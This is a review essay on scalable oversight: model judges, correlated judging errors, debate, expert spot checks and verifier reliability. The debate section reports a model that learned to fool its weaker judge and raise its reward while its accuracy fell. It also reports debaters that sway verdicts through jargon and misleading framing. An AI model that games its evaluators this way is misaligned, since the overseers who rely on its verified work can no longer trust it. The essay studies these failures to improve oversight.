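Before using a model judge, someone has to decide which questions need one. For example, a financial firm might have to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If the firm leaves that decision to a program that only looks for the word "conflict", it will certify disclosures that nobody has assessed.

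In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models to sort 832 conditions into those a fixed procedure could settle and those that needed judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On a set of rules for an AI agent, however, they wrongly classed 29% to 71% of the conditions that needed judgement as checkable. This mistake is more dangerous than the reverse, because nobody will send those conditions to a judge or a person.

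On financial and AI regulations, some models erred mainly in one direction and some in the other. GPT-4o made the dangerous mistake on only 1% of judgement conditions there, but on 71% of those in the agent rules. A company therefore can't test models on one set of rules and assume the most cautious will stay cautious on another. The agent rules included only 24 judgement conditions, a model supplied the reference labels, and most of the four models are old. But a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, at 92%.

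Rhodes also wrote the checks and compared their verdicts with a reference judge's. Agreement ranged from 30% to 77%, but higher agreement didn't mean more of the conditions were checkable. A better test was to change the facts a check should depend on and see whether its verdict changed, then reword the record and see whether the verdict stayed the same.

A stronger judge doesn't necessarily help either. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save their past solutions, score them and reuse them on similar tasks. Without an answer key, a model has to supply the scores, and a wrong solution with a high score can mislead the agent repeatedly. More capable judges scored more accurately overall, but they still tended to overrate the same wrong solutions that the agent overrated.

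For example, suppose an agent has saved 80 right solutions and 20 wrong ones, and rates them all highly. Judge A accepts all 80 right solutions and 18 of the wrong ones, so 82% of its verdicts are correct. Judge B accepts 68 right solutions and 8 wrong ones, so 80% of its verdicts are correct. About 89% of the solutions Judge B accepts are right, compared with 82% for Judge A, which is barely better than the 80% in the original collection. Judge B is less accurate overall but helps more because its mistakes differ from the agent's.

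In a test on database queries, an agent without a memory got 52.4% right, and one that scored its own memories got 54.0%. Lowering the scores of suspect memories, without using an answer key, raised this to 56.9%. So the self-graded memory added 1.6 points on average, but the inflated scores seem to have kept the agent from gaining another 2.9.

### Why a panel of judges can be worth little more than one

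If two judges each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they always miss the same errors, together they still miss 10%. In between, with a miss rate of q and a correlation of ρ between their misses,

chance that both miss = q² + ρq(1 − q)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when the models chose the better of two responses. If the same correlation applied to missed errors, and two judges each missed 10% of errors, about 6% of all errors would get past both.

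The three judge models came from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these three were equivalent to about 1.4. On a set of safety comparisons, their errors were about as strongly correlated, and a majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the individual models.

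Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence bears on another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and on those they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never be unanimously wrong. (The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so on some items the models may have given a defensible minority answer.)

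A panel of judges can still be worth using. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges for online shopping data provided only as much information as about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel beat each individual judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

Choosing less similar judges helps only sometimes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on one knowledge test, a model of the same size from another family checked answers as well as a much stronger model, but on another test, stronger checkers tended to do better. Hossain and colleagues added five weak open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models, which made the panel's errors much less correlated. On general comparisons, however, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus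 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

Judges can also make the same mistake because they see the same incomplete evidence. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes an archive search that returned at most 20 documents and displayed "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched. Three model judges saw this output and an answer stating that the archive held exactly 20 such documents, and all three accepted the answer. They accepted all 30 false answers of this and two similar kinds, so all 90 verdicts were wrong. After Jeffries rewrote the tool's messages to state what was missing, the judges rejected all 30 answers.

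The judges' decisions also depended on what they were asked. In a further test, Jeffries used 46 false answers that agents had written themselves. Judges who had the missing facts but were asked only whether an answer was "supported" accepted 61%. Judges who were asked whether it was "correct", but didn't have the facts, accepted 98%. Those who had the facts and were asked whether the answer was "correct" accepted none. A company that has one model check another's legal memo should therefore let the checker search the law independently, because a checker that sees only the first model's sources can't notice an exception missing from them.

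### Letting the verifier decline

A harness can also use a verifier to accept only some of the work and leave the rest to people. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a system that rewrites an answer as a series of small steps, each justified by a citation, a calculation or a fact stated in the question. Model judges check every step, and the system declines the answer if it can't resolve a serious objection. Saldivar and Slivinski tested it on 185 expert-level exam questions with known answers.

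| | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 185 | 155 | 83.8% |
| Certified | 105 | 97 | 92.4% |
| Declined | 80 | 58 | 72.5% |

The table counts the original model's answers. (Theoria can revise an answer before certifying it, and 96 of its 105 final answers matched the key.) Theoria declined 80 answers, including 22 of the 30 wrong ones but also 58 right ones, so the false-pass rate was 27% and the false-fail rate was 37%. If an expert answered all the declined questions correctly, the company would have 8 errors instead of 30, and the expert would have handled 43% of the questions.

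When Claude Opus simply rated its confidence in each answer, 97 of the 105 it rated highest were also right, so the elaborate checking wasn't what made the certified answers more accurate. In a separate test on 95 arguments with planted errors, checking step by step caught 90, while a judge reading each argument as a whole caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, of which step-by-step checking caught 29 out of 32 and the judge caught 20. Overlooking a legal exception is a similar error, so the step-by-step format might help with legal memos. But if Theoria misreads the question at the start, every later step can still look valid.

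### Expert review and smaller questions

Experts can check work that has no answer key, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect them to miss more of an agent's errors than of a human colleague's. Agents make mistakes that people rarely would. For example, an agent may give a test for hidden scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some future arguments may also be too hard for people to follow. Training on human approval also removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

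For example, suppose an agent makes ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones in every hundred memos, and reviewers catch all the obvious errors but only two of the subtle ones. If training then eliminates the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones, reviewers will find two errors instead of twelve. The agent has improved, but reviewers still miss eight errors, as many as before. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but don't measure it, so its size in practice is unknown.

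Few experts can judge every part of a complicated case. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to use experts who each know only one field. A cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still be able to rule out a heart condition, and with enough partial verdicts like this, evaluators can estimate how often an AI system is right. The method is better suited to questions with a fixed list of possible answers than to a policy paper.

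Dividing work into smaller questions can make it easier to check, provided those questions still cover what matters. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes earlier research in which delegating parts of a task helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions established what a conversation was about but did not address whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

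When work is divided into parts, someone also has to combine the results. Suppose a safety case rests on five experiments, each with a 20% chance of being misleading. If the experiments are independent, the chance that all five mislead is about 1 in 3,000. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 1 in 5. Reviewers could check each experiment carefully and still be badly wrong about the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues say that current methods of dividing up work have no good solution to this problem.

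### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model chooses between them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using unfamiliar topics in science and technology and arranging for about half the judges to start with a false belief. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted a real market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Debate seems to have helped people correct false beliefs, but it left them only slightly more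 accurate than chance. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

Among the model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but that drop could be due to chance.

Debaters can also win through style. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side was given extra jargon, longer speeches, fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only versions that swayed at least one of six models and pushed none the other way, so a randomly chosen trick would probably have less effect, but training a model to win debates would also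 select for tricks that work.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The criticism helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. The judge's false-pass rate fell by 7 to 10 points, with little change in false fails. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

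Debate may be more valuable during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge, using the answer key only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the answer key supplied the rewards. The critic also kept accuracy near its peak. This matters more than the higher peak when there is no answer key, because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training.

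This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The limit fixed that, but it could also stop a critic from explaining a complicated flaw.

Models can also help a judge by working together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. For the memo about customer records, that point might be whether a particular exception covers health data. The approach would fail if both models overlooked the exception, because they would have no disagreement to resolve.

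### Spot checks and later outcomes

Checking a random sample gives a direct estimate of how often the work is wrong. If experts check 60 randomly chosen memos and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the memos have one. To get that limit below 1%, they would have to check about 300 and again find none. These figures assume that experts catch every error in the memos they read. If they catch only half, the limits double.

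Model judges can reduce expert checking, but the reduction is limited when the work comes from a model at least as capable as the judge. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that in this case no statistical correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Experts' time is therefore probably best spent on a random sample plus the highest-stakes cases, with separate records for each, because mixing them would make the estimated error rate unrepresentative.

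Some errors come to light later, for example when a court rules on a contract or a policy misses its target. There seems to be little research on using such outcomes to check AI agents. These outcomes often arrive slowly and cover only some of the work. Most contracts never reach a court, so a bad clause can go unnoticed for years, and the disputed contracts aren't a random sample. By the time enough outcomes have arrived, a company will probably have replaced the model that wrote its contracts.

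### Rules for relying on a verifier

A verifier's error rates need measuring again whenever the model it checks changes or, for a model judge, whenever the judge's own model, instructions or sources change. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested a model judge on their own platform that was supposed to give training data a lower score if a few tasks dominated it. As deployed, the judge gave the same score, 0.250, in all 40 test runs, however unbalanced the data. Two larger models responded to the imbalance when given the same inputs.

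Nobody had noticed because the judge always returned a plausible number. Wang and Qi recommend removing the information a judge is supposed to use and checking that its score changes. A similar test for legal memos would be to delete an important exception from a memo that experts have approved and see whether the judge now rejects it.

High-stakes work should also stay reversible, because some errors will get past any verifier. Wang and Qi changed the instructions of a customer-service agent for an airline and then tried to undo the changes. Restoring a saved copy of the old instructions brought back the old behaviour. When they had the system write a reversal instead, the share of tasks with the same outcome as before was 16 points lower than normal variation would explain. They would let a change run without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured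 the verifier's reliability. (They tested only changes to instructions, on a small number of tasks.)

Restoring the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. While the changes were in effect, they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, and in real use some of those outcomes could be refunds or cancelled bookings. Keeping work reversible therefore also means delaying its consequences. An agent could draft a court filing for a lawyer to submit, or prepare a payment that goes out a day later.

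Any safety argument that quotes a reliability figure should name the verifier behind it. In the Theoria result, the system certified 105 of 185 exam questions with known answers, and the original model was right on 92% of those. People would have to deal with the other 80, and nobody has measured the figure for questions without an answer key. Summarizing this as "the system is right 92% of the time" would be misleading. A reader deciding whether to use the system for legal advice should be told that the most relevant evidence is missing.

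### Whether better models will be better judges

There is some evidence that many of these problems might shrink as models improve. In the general comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right far more often than the older open-weight judges, which averaged 66%. Elasky and colleagues also found that debate helped in the most capable combinations of models they tested.

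Better judges will have to catch better models' mistakes, though. Iyengar found that tests passed a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs, and judges may likewise pass a larger share of its bad memos. Fewer bad memos might still get through overall, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes. A company would welcome that, but it would be much less reassuring to someone who relies on the judge to catch a rare but catastrophic error, because the judge would miss a larger share of errors.

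To test the optimistic view, researchers could have several generations of models write legal memos and judge one another's work. Experts who didn't know which model wrote each memo would decide which memos contained serious errors. If the optimistic view is right, each new generation will miss a smaller share of the errors in its own generation's memos, and models from different companies won't increasingly miss the same errors. The researchers should then train the writing models to get higher ratings from the judging models and repeat the measurements, since a judge that works well on ordinary memos may still miss many errors in memos from a model trained to get its approval.
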